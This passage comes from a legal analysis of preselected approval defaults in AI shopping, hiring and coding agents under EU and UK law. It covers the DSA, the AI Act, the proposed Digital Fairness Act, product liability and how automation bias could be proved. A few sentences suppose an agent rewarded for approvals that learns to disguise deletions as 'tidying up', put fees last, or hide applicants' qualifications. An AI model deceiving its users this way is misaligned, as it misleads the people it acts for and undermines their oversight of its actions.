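The CJEU also accepted that an authority that has found the practice unfair may impose a reasonable interval between the two contracts, unless a milder measure would work equally well. For a shopping assistant, a similar order might require the maker to offer "always allow" only after the consumer has approved a few purchases one at a time, rather than on the set-up screen. The maker would argue that leaving the box unticked by default is milder and works equally well, which might be true if consumers then read the option before ticking it.

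### Online platforms and what other laws leave over

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An online platform stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, as marketplaces, app stores and social networks do. An independent assistant that talks privately with one shopper normally does neither, so Article 25 would not normally cover it. Small companies are also exempt.

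The ban could cover a marketplace's own assistant, but Article 25 excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. A prompt to buy shoes falls under the directive, and a prompt to share personal data falls under the GDPR. Article 25 therefore covers very little of a consumer's dealings with a shopping assistant. SVRV's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, argues that the ban's scope is too unclear for authorities to enforce it effectively.

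Article 25 still shows which designs worry legislators. It lets the Commission issue guidelines on giving one choice more prominence and on repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made. An assistant that asked every day whether the shopper was ready to stop confirming orders would be a clear example of repeated asking.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

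The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle to applying the ban to most shopping assistants. One small unwanted purchase, such as a pair of socks, does not meet it. The Act's recitals include harm that accumulates over time, so an assistant that steadily drained a person's savings could meet the requirement. It is less clear whether a regulator could add up small losses across thousands of shoppers, as the FTC can under its unfairness test.

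A court may also hesitate to call a fixed, visible tick that the consumer can clear purposefully manipulative. An agent that writes its own prompts fits the ban better. If a maker rewards its model for getting approvals, the model may learn to call a deletion "tidying up" or to mention a fee last. In its preliminary answer on how the Act treats agents, the Commission notes that the prohibition may require safeguards in an agent's design. A sensible safeguard would be to have ordinary software, rather than the model, fill in the price, the seller and the action on every prompt.

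*From Dark Patterns to Fair Play*, an overview by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that chatbots and customer service assistants have minimal obligations under the Act unless they use explicitly manipulative practices. Most approval defaults are far from explicitly manipulative.

### The United Kingdom

The UK moved its version of the EU directive into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and the new rules have applied since April 2025. The basic test is much the same. British courts may take *Compass Banca* into account, but it doesn't bind them.

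Under the 2024 Act, an "invitation to purchase" gives a consumer enough information about a product and its price to decide whether to buy it. Leaving certain important information out of such an invitation is unfair even if nobody proves that the omission changed anyone's decision. An approval prompt reading "Buy these running shoes for £70?" looks like an invitation to purchase. If the prompt omits an unavoidable £6 delivery charge, the CMA would not need an experiment to show that shoppers were misled. It would still need an experiment to challenge the preselected "yes", unless the default added a paid extra of the kind Marks Electrical had to refund.

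The CMA's 2026 guidance on AI agents concentrates on businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. Under the guidance, a shop is responsible for a misleading prompt even if a software company supplied the model. When an assistant acts for the consumer, its maker is also a trader, because it supplies the assistant, and so has its own duties to that consumer. It is less clear when the maker is responsible for a bad order placed with an honest shop. Misreading "size 42" is a mistake rather than an unfair practice, but a maker that knew about the error and kept charging for the service would find that harder to argue.

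### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and adds a chapter on digital markets. A regulation applies directly, without 27 national versions. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), the impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of people's time.

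The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text, and neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarised the proposal the day after its publication. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. According to the timetable in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a German collection of expert reactions, the whole Act should be binding by 2030.

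#### The general ban and the blacklist

Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would cover every business with an online interface, including the maker of an independent assistant. To act against a preselected "yes", an authority would still have to show that it was likely to affect consumers.

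It would not have to do so for practices on the blacklist. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade-press article, Dolejš counts 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. The dark patterns include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, adds fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

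None of the entries these two writers describe bans a preselected answer as such. *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report* reports that Parliament's 2025 resolution on protecting minors online urged the Commission to consider blacklisting "pre-ticked choices" and undue prominence. A large "Continue" button with the refusal hidden in a menu might suggest that there is only one option, but a prompt with "yes" selected and an equally visible "no" beside it does not.

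The entry on repeated attempts does not cover asking a shopper to approve each new order, because each order is a new decision. But it seems to apply if the shopper has chosen to confirm everything and the assistant keeps suggesting that they stop. A confirmation prompt with a third button, "Yes, and don't ask again", falls between these two cases. The shopper has to see the prompt anyway, but the maker also uses it to invite them, at every purchase, to give up confirmation.

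The Commission could add practices to the digital part of the blacklist later by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. At present only the EU's legislators can change the list. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects argument over whether new outright bans are too essential to delegate.

Shops may also preselect options in the hope that the assistant will leave them selected, as most of those Tang and colleagues tested did. Article 10 protects consumers, but here no consumer has seen the page. A court could still find that the shop distorted the consumer's economic behaviour, since the consumer ends up paying. In 2025 the law professor Christoph Busch urged the EU not to draft the Act as if a human made every transaction (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*).

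#### A compulsory choice about confirmation

Article 26 comes closer to regulating an approval default than any rule in force. It covers traders that supply consumers with software that can conclude contracts for them. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, explains that such software includes a retailer's own assistant and an independent one that buys from many shops. Article 26 applies even if the user approves every purchase.

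On first use, the consumer would have to choose expressly between three settings:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, by criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
- confirm none.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asked for confirmation, it would first have to display key information, including the price and the seller's identity. The trader would also have to send the consumer a lasting record of the choice, according to Dolejš.

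The hypothetical assistant's set-up screen, with "always allow purchases" already ticked, would almost certainly breach the new chapter, for much the same reason that the pre-ticked cookie box in *Planet49* failed. An authority would not need to prove that the tick changed anyone's behaviour, because a breach of the chapter is unfair in itself.

A timer would also be hard to defend for consumers who chose to confirm, because an assistant that buys after thirty seconds of silence is buying without confirmation. A maker that offered all three settings but made "confirm none" large and bright could breach Article 29. That article bans interface designs that undermine compliance with the new chapter, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

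But Article 26 permits full autonomy once the consumer has chosen it, and it sets no spending limit. If a shopper asks to confirm only orders above €50, the assistant could place ten orders of €45 each overnight, €450 in all, without asking. The payment exemption for small purchases limits the running total for this reason. Under Article 26, the consumer would have such a limit only if the assistant offered one and the consumer thought to set it.

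If the assistant's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, it must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the consumer's setting. An assistant funded by subscriptions could therefore order detergent on its own, while one that earns a commission on it would have to ask. If most assistants earn commissions, shoppers might see so many prompts that they stop reading them. That risk seems small for somebody who places two or three orders a week, and the prompts would appear where the provider has the most reason to steer the choice.

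Article 26 excludes financial services, and it concerns only contracts. Deleting files, sending emails and publishing a draft are outside it.

#### Fines and criticism

For widespread cross-border infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A maker with a worldwide turnover of €5 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million. In coordinated cases, national authorities would keep the power to impose fines, with a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If the same maker had a turnover of €500 million in those countries, a 4% fine would be €20 million.

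Before the proposal was published, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that the Act would duplicate existing law and that safeguards on transparency and human oversight already apply to automation. The second point is mostly wrong for shopping assistants, because Article 14 does not normally cover them. Busch concludes instead that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates AI buying agents and that the proposal fills the gap. He has a stake in the question, since the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work about agents, but the texts of the two laws support his conclusion.

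Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposal leaves too much work to consumers. She mainly criticizes its rules on addictive features such as autoplay, under which companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where people blame the law for tedious choices. Her criticism fits Article 26 less well, because consumers would make one choice at the start, and nobody can avoid deciding whether an agent may spend money on its own. But a consumer who has never used such an agent has little basis for choosing among the three settings, and may not return to them later.

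Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the blacklist but think it should extend to offline practices. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, because the Act would govern ordinary shops as well as websites. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 12 months is a short time to redesign consumer interfaces across the internet. Makers of shopping agents may find the redesign easier than most companies, since many of their products are new and change every few weeks.

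### Why the recruiter is mostly outside these rules

Most of the rules protect only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. The recruiter with "approve all" preselected is acting for an employer, so those rules don't cover the recruiter, however manipulative the screen is.

| Rule | The shopper | The recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Protected | Not protected |
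| Article 25, Digital Services Act | Only on an online platform, and seldom for purchases | Possibly, if the hiring agent is part of an online platform |
| Article 5(1)(a), AI Act | Only against significant harm | Only against significant harm, which may be harm to applicants |
| UK Act of 2024 | Protected | Not protected |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Protected | Not protected |

National law can extend protection to businesses. Germany's unfair competition statute, for example, applies its ban on aggressive practices to other market participants, including businesses. But a preselected button would rarely count as aggressive, because it puts little pressure on anyone.

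Article 25 protects a platform's users whether or not they are consumers. If a public jobs site builds a hiring agent into the pages where employers manage applications, a recruiter using those pages is a user of the platform, and the exclusion for consumer practices does not apply. The site would probably argue that the recruiter's screen is a private tool and not part of the platform. If that argument failed, Article 25 might give the recruiter more protection than it gives most shoppers.

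The AI Act's ban covers harm to "another person", so a rejected applicant's loss could count even though the agent influenced only the recruiter. The technique is again the difficulty, because a preselected "approve all" is careless design. Showing purposeful manipulation would take more, such as a model that hides an applicant's qualifications because recruiters then approve faster. Article 14's duty of effective oversight is much better suited to the ordinary version of the hiring agent.

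The same division applies to the coding agent's customers. A developer is a professional when using the agent for an employer and a consumer when using it to build a family website, but the approval prompt is the same in both cases.

### Convenience or manipulation

The maker of a shopping assistant could argue that ticking "always allow" by default gives most customers what they want. People use an assistant because they would rather not shop, and anyone who wants to approve every order can use the shop's website. The maker could add that no screen is neutral, because even three unselected options appear in some order.

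Existing law allows this defence, because a default is not unfair under the directive's general clause if consumers would have made the same decision without it. The most useful evidence is therefore what consumers choose when nothing is preselected. If 80% of customers keep a ticked "always allow" box, but only 30% choose that option from a list with nothing selected, the tick determines the setting for about half of all customers.

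Some of that half may not care, in which case the tick saved them a decision. To find out, the maker could interrupt them after the first few automatic orders, list what the assistant bought, and ask them to choose again with nothing selected. The question must require an answer, or the default effect would keep people where they are. If 3% switched to confirming purchases, the maker could fairly say it had guessed its customers' wishes, but a figure of 40% would mean that many had been spending money under a setting they didn't want.

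An authority would also want to know how the maker earns its money and how it chose the design. If the maker tested two screens and kept the one with fewer returned orders, it was probably trying to serve its customers. Keeping the screen with more sales despite more returns would be harder to defend. The cost of a mistake also matters, since a shopper can send back shoes but may lose the full price of a hotel room.

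If Anthropic's change of default in Claude Code had concerned purchases, it would have met these standards reasonably well, because Anthropic announced it openly. An assistant that takes a commission on every order and never mentions its approval setting again after set-up would be much harder to justify.

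## Who could enforce a duty on approval defaults, and with what proof

No authority can yet fine a provider under Article 14 of the AI Act for a badly designed approval prompt. The article was due to apply to hiring agents from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that postponed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

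Under the European Union's amended timetable, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the 2027 date.

A hiring agent that is already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A provider could therefore launch one in November 2027 with "approve all" preselected and keep that default. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider had not planned for and that affects compliance or alters the product's purpose. Replacing the recruiter's approval with an automated check might well qualify, but changing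 a button's colour would not. Since makers of AI agents change them every few weeks, few products are likely to keep the exemption for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

### What authorities can do before December 2027

Enforcement of the rest of the Act began on 2 August 2026. It covers the rules on prohibited practices, general-purpose models, transparency and AI literacy, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Of these, only the ban on manipulative techniques is likely to affect an approval default directly, and it applies only where there is significant harm.

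Authorities also have a procedure for AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the provision reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, a national authority evaluates the system and, if it breaks the Act's rules, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. But the authority can evaluate the system only against rules that already apply, and Article 14 does not yet apply.

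Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* describes a stronger power, which lets an authority order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Authorities probably cannot use this power against a hiring agent now, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start in December 2027. After that date, Article 82 may be the easiest way to change a default, because the authority would not have to decide between the narrow and broad readings of Article 14. It would have to show that the screen puts applicants' rights at risk, for instance because recruiters who use it let discriminatory rejections through.

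Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on data protection law. If an employer's recruiters approve batches without reading them, a data protection authority can already act under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Authorities, fines and complaints

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* reproduces the AI Act's provisions on fines. The table compares the Act's maximum fines with those in the other laws that matter most for approval defaults.

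| Law | Who enforces it | What they can order | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | National market surveillance authority, or the Commission's AI Office | Correction, withdrawal or recall of the product | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | The same | The same | €35 million or 7% |
| GDPR, automated decisions and consent | Data protection authority | Changes to the use of data, or an end to it | €20 million or 4% |
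| GDPR, data protection by default | Data protection authority | The same | €10 million or 2% |
| EU consumer law | National consumer authority | An end to the practice | In coordinated cases, a ceiling of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| UK consumer law | Competition and Markets Authority | Changes to the practice, and refunds | 10% of worldwide turnover |

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the maximum fine is the higher of the two. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower one. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for a breach of Article 14, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

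Which authority supervises a hiring agent depends on who made the model inside it. The AI Office has exclusive competence if the same company developed both the agent and its general-purpose model, with exceptions that do not include recruitment. If Google sold a hiring agent based on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise Google. A start-up that built its agent on Gemini would answer to a national authority, and so would an employer that used either product.

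The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and demand explanations of how a system works. If a company ignores its decision, the Office can impose a further penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €274,000 a day for the company with €2 billion in annual turnover. The Office can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. A provider might promise to leave "approve all" unselected, and the case would end without a ruling on whether Article 14 forbids the preselection. The FTC's settlements with Apple and Google were weak precedents for the same reason, though the AI Office must publish its decisions.

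According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give national authorities full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system. Authorities can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough. That restriction hardly matters for a preselected button, which an inspector can see without the code. Results from the provider's own trials would be much more valuable than the code, especially if they showed recruiters approving whole batches without reading them.

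Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the applicant cannot make it impose a fine. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will probably help applicants more in practice, because it entitles them to an explanation of the part the AI system played in certain decisions. This would help them show that the agent had handled their case, which three of the Cigna plaintiffs could not do.

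None of the leading cases on formal review, pre-ticked boxes or unapproved purchases concerned an AI agent's approval prompt, so a provider has to judge whether its default is lawful from cases about credit scores, cookies and children's games. A court or authority somewhere may have ruled on an approval prompt, since data protection and consumer law already apply to agents and many national decisions attract little attention. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. But the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 14, and these could settle the status of a preselected answer before a dispute arises.

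### Consumer organisations

A federation of consumer organisations, not a public authority, brought the *Planet49* and *ebookers.com* cases. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets designated organisations bring similar cases under a long list of laws. They can ask for an order to stop a practice, or for remedies such as compensation and refunds. The European Commission's *Article 110* adds the AI Act to that list, and has applied since 27 July 2026.

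The organisation does not have to prove that any consumer lost money, or that the company acted intentionally or negligently, to obtain an order stopping a practice. It can challenge a pre-ticked "always allow purchases" box by showing the court the set-up screen and arguing about the law, without first finding customers who received goods they did not want. Claims for compensation are harder because somebody has to show who lost what.

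The directive protects the collective interests of consumers, so it does not help a recruiter who objects to the hiring agent's screen. It is doubtful that job applicants count as consumers, because they are looking for work rather than buying something. Under the GDPR, however, applicants can authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, and member states may let such organisations act without individual authorisation.

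### An approval default as a product defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers certain kinds of damage can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. An approval default is part of the design, so it could make the product defective. Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens the defence that the set-up screen told users to read every prompt. But the directive does not treat a product as defective just because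 a better one exists, so a claimant would have to show more than that the next version left the box empty.

The kinds of damage are the main limit.

| What the agent does | Whether the directive covers the loss |
|---|---|
| Deletes a hobbyist's family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes a freelance designer's client files | No, because the designer uses the data for work |
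| Orders unwanted shoes for €80 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Rejects a qualified job applicant | No, because lost income and discrimination are not covered on their own |
| Switches off the heating, so that an elderly person falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |

Causation may be the weakest part of a claim about a default. Suppose, as in the shopping example, that 80 of 100 customers keep a ticked "always allow" box, but only 30 would tick it themselves. If those 30 are all among the 80, the other 50 granted a standing approval only because the box was already ticked. They make up 62.5% of the customers who kept the tick, so a court that asked only whether the default probably led a particular customer who kept it to grant a standing approval could say yes.

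The customer must also show that a fresh prompt would have saved the photographs. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command when asked. If that rate applied here, the unticked box would have prevented the loss in 62.5% × 13.6% of cases, or about 8.5%. Few courts would find causation on that figure. The customer would need evidence about their own case, such as proof that the prompt would have named a folder called "Family photos" and that they had refused similar requests before.

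The maker holds much of this evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose what it has, and if the maker withholds it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the damage, although the directive can ease that burden too where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court may reduce the compensation if the customer's own carelessness contributed to the damage. A customer who opened a menu to select "always allow" would be more likely to face that reduction than one who left a pre-ticked box unchanged.

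### Why one decision cannot show automation bias

Under Article 14, an authority has to establish whether the overseer was aware of automation bias, which is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the law already has ways to prove states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. They argue that if automation bias occurs, it could serve as evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make people effectively aware of it. An authority would still have difficulty showing that the bias occurred.

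A recruiter who takes four seconds to approve an AI agent's recommendation to reject a well-qualified applicant may have trusted the agent too much. They may also have read the application earlier, disliked the applicant's university, or been trying to finish before lunch. A single approval can't show which explanation is right, so psychologists look for a pattern over many decisions, usually in an experiment that compares people who see the machine's recommendation with people who do not. The comparison matters because if recruiters would have rejected the applicant without the agent, its recommendation did not cause the mistake.

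Re-creating the recruiter's working conditions after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier consider whether a standard psychological test could help, similar to the Implicit Association Test that researchers have tried for unconscious prejudice. Researchers still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour, which reduces its value as evidence. Automation bias also mainly concerns where people direct their attention, so a test of mental associations would not measure it.

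An authority must also know what the right decision was. Two competent recruiters may disagree about the same CV, and a batch that meets the provider's fairness threshold may still be unlawful. Without an agreed answer, the authority may treat a rejection as a missed mistake when it is only a decision that another recruiter would have made differently.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert review of the conditions is currently the only viable way to prove automation bias. A psychologist could examine what the employer told recruiters about the bias and check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention. The material for this review would come from the Act's duties on documentation, record-keeping and transparency. They note that in past cases with uncertain science, the Court of Justice has considered experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private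 institutions.

An expert of this kind can say that a screen is likely to make people over-rely on the agent, but usually not that it did so in one applicant's case. That testimony may be enough under Article 14, because the provider's duty is to design a system that people can oversee effectively. It would be weaker evidence for an applicant seeking compensation for a particular rejection.

### Checklists and experiments

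*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance before anyone complains. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer is trained, knows about over-reliance and has a stop button. Or researchers could have people oversee the system for a set time and record whether they notice and override bad outputs.

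A small company can complete a checklist cheaply, without hiring psychologists. But a provider can tick every item even if recruiters never read an application. More detailed items, such as a maximum length for an overseer's shift, would help, but Langer and colleagues see no natural end to such a list. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can later justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

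Experiments measure what people do, but they require specialists in research design, and their results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often a company would have to repeat them. A rule requiring a new experiment after each update would be unworkable for an agent that changes every few weeks. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments only where the checklist gives no clear answer. They offer this as a position for debate and report no experiment.

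Approval defaults are a good subject for an experiment because the two designs can be identical except for one setting.

### A test for the hiring agent

A provider could plant errors of the kind AESIA recommends to test whether preselecting "approve all" makes recruiters miss more mistaken rejections. To ensure that the planted rejections are clearly wrong, the provider could have three experienced recruiters independently assess a pool of invented applications, then plant rejections only of applicants all three would invite to interview. The test would not measure how the default affects decisions about borderline applicants.

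The provider then hides one planted error in each batch of 50 proposed rejections. More errors per batch would make the test cheaper but less realistic, because people who keep finding mistakes start to look for them. Each recruiter reviews ten batches in a test environment. Half of the recruiters, chosen at random, see "approve all" preselected, and the other half see nothing selected. Everything else stays the same, including the time available.

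The result is the share of planted errors that each group catches. The provider should also count the justified rejections that recruiters overturn, because a recruiter who overturned every rejection would catch every planted error without using any judgement.

The number of recruiters depends on how large a difference the provider wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors needed with each default is roughly

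n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares caught with the two defaults. If recruiters catch 40% with "approve all" preselected and 60% with nothing selected, n is 7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95.

That formula is correct only if the results are independent, but ten planted errors shown to one recruiter provide less evidence than ten shown to ten different recruiters. If each recruiter sees ten errors and the correlation between one recruiter's results is 0.2, an assumption that a pilot study should check, the provider needs 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8 times as many planted errors.

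| Caught with "approve all" preselected | Caught with nothing selected | Planted errors per default, before the correction | Recruiters per default, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 95 | 27 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 | 108 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,531 | 429 |

A recruiter who spends a minute on each application needs 8 hours and 20 minutes for the ten batches. The first test would take 54 recruiters a total of 450 hours and cost €18,000 at €40 an hour. The last would take 858 recruiters 7,150 hours and cost €286,000. A large provider could afford any of these tests, but a small one could reasonably test only for a large effect. The cost would fall if each recruiter used both screens in random order, though some might realise during the first half what the test was about.

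Even a successful test would measure the effect imprecisely. If the first test produced exactly 40% and 60%, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percentage points. That would be good evidence that the preselection makes oversight worse, but poor evidence of how many applicants it harms. An inconclusive test of a handful of recruiters would not show that the default is harmless, because a test that small would miss most real differences.

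Approval times can add to this evidence, and employers can collect them in ordinary use. If assessing an application takes at least 20 seconds, a batch of 50 takes at least 16 minutes and 40 seconds. A recruiter who approves that batch 40 seconds after opening it cannot have read it on that screen. A long approval time proves much less, because the recruiter may have left the batch open during a meeting. The log should therefore also record which applications the recruiter opened and which answer was preselected when they clicked. An employer that keeps these records is monitoring its recruiters closely, so it has to comply with data protection law.

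The provider's test cannot replace the employer's logs as evidence, because recruiters in the test had a minute for each application. If the employer allows only nine seconds, its recruiters may miss nearly everything with either default, and the provider's good result is no defence for the employer.

### A rule that an inspector can check from the screen

Enforcing a ban on preselecting approval would require none of this. An inspector would open the product, check whether "approve all" was selected by default and take a screenshot. The provider could check its own compliance just as easily before release. Some disputes would remain, because companies often show different screens to different users and change them without notice. A duty to keep copies of every screen, like the one Amazon accepted for Prime, would help resolve them.

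But such a ban might achieve little. A provider could remove the default selection and leave a large "approve all" button that lets a recruiter reject fifty people with one click. It could also make refusal slower, or start each session in a mode that shows no prompts. The inspector would find no breach, and recruiters might read no more than before.

A duty of effective oversight covers all these designs and any invented later, but the authority has to prove how the design affects people. Legislators could reduce that burden by presuming that oversight is ineffective when approval is preselected, unless the provider's own test shows otherwise. An inspector would still need only a screenshot to open a case. The provider would then have to pay for a test or remove the preselection, and most would probably remove it.
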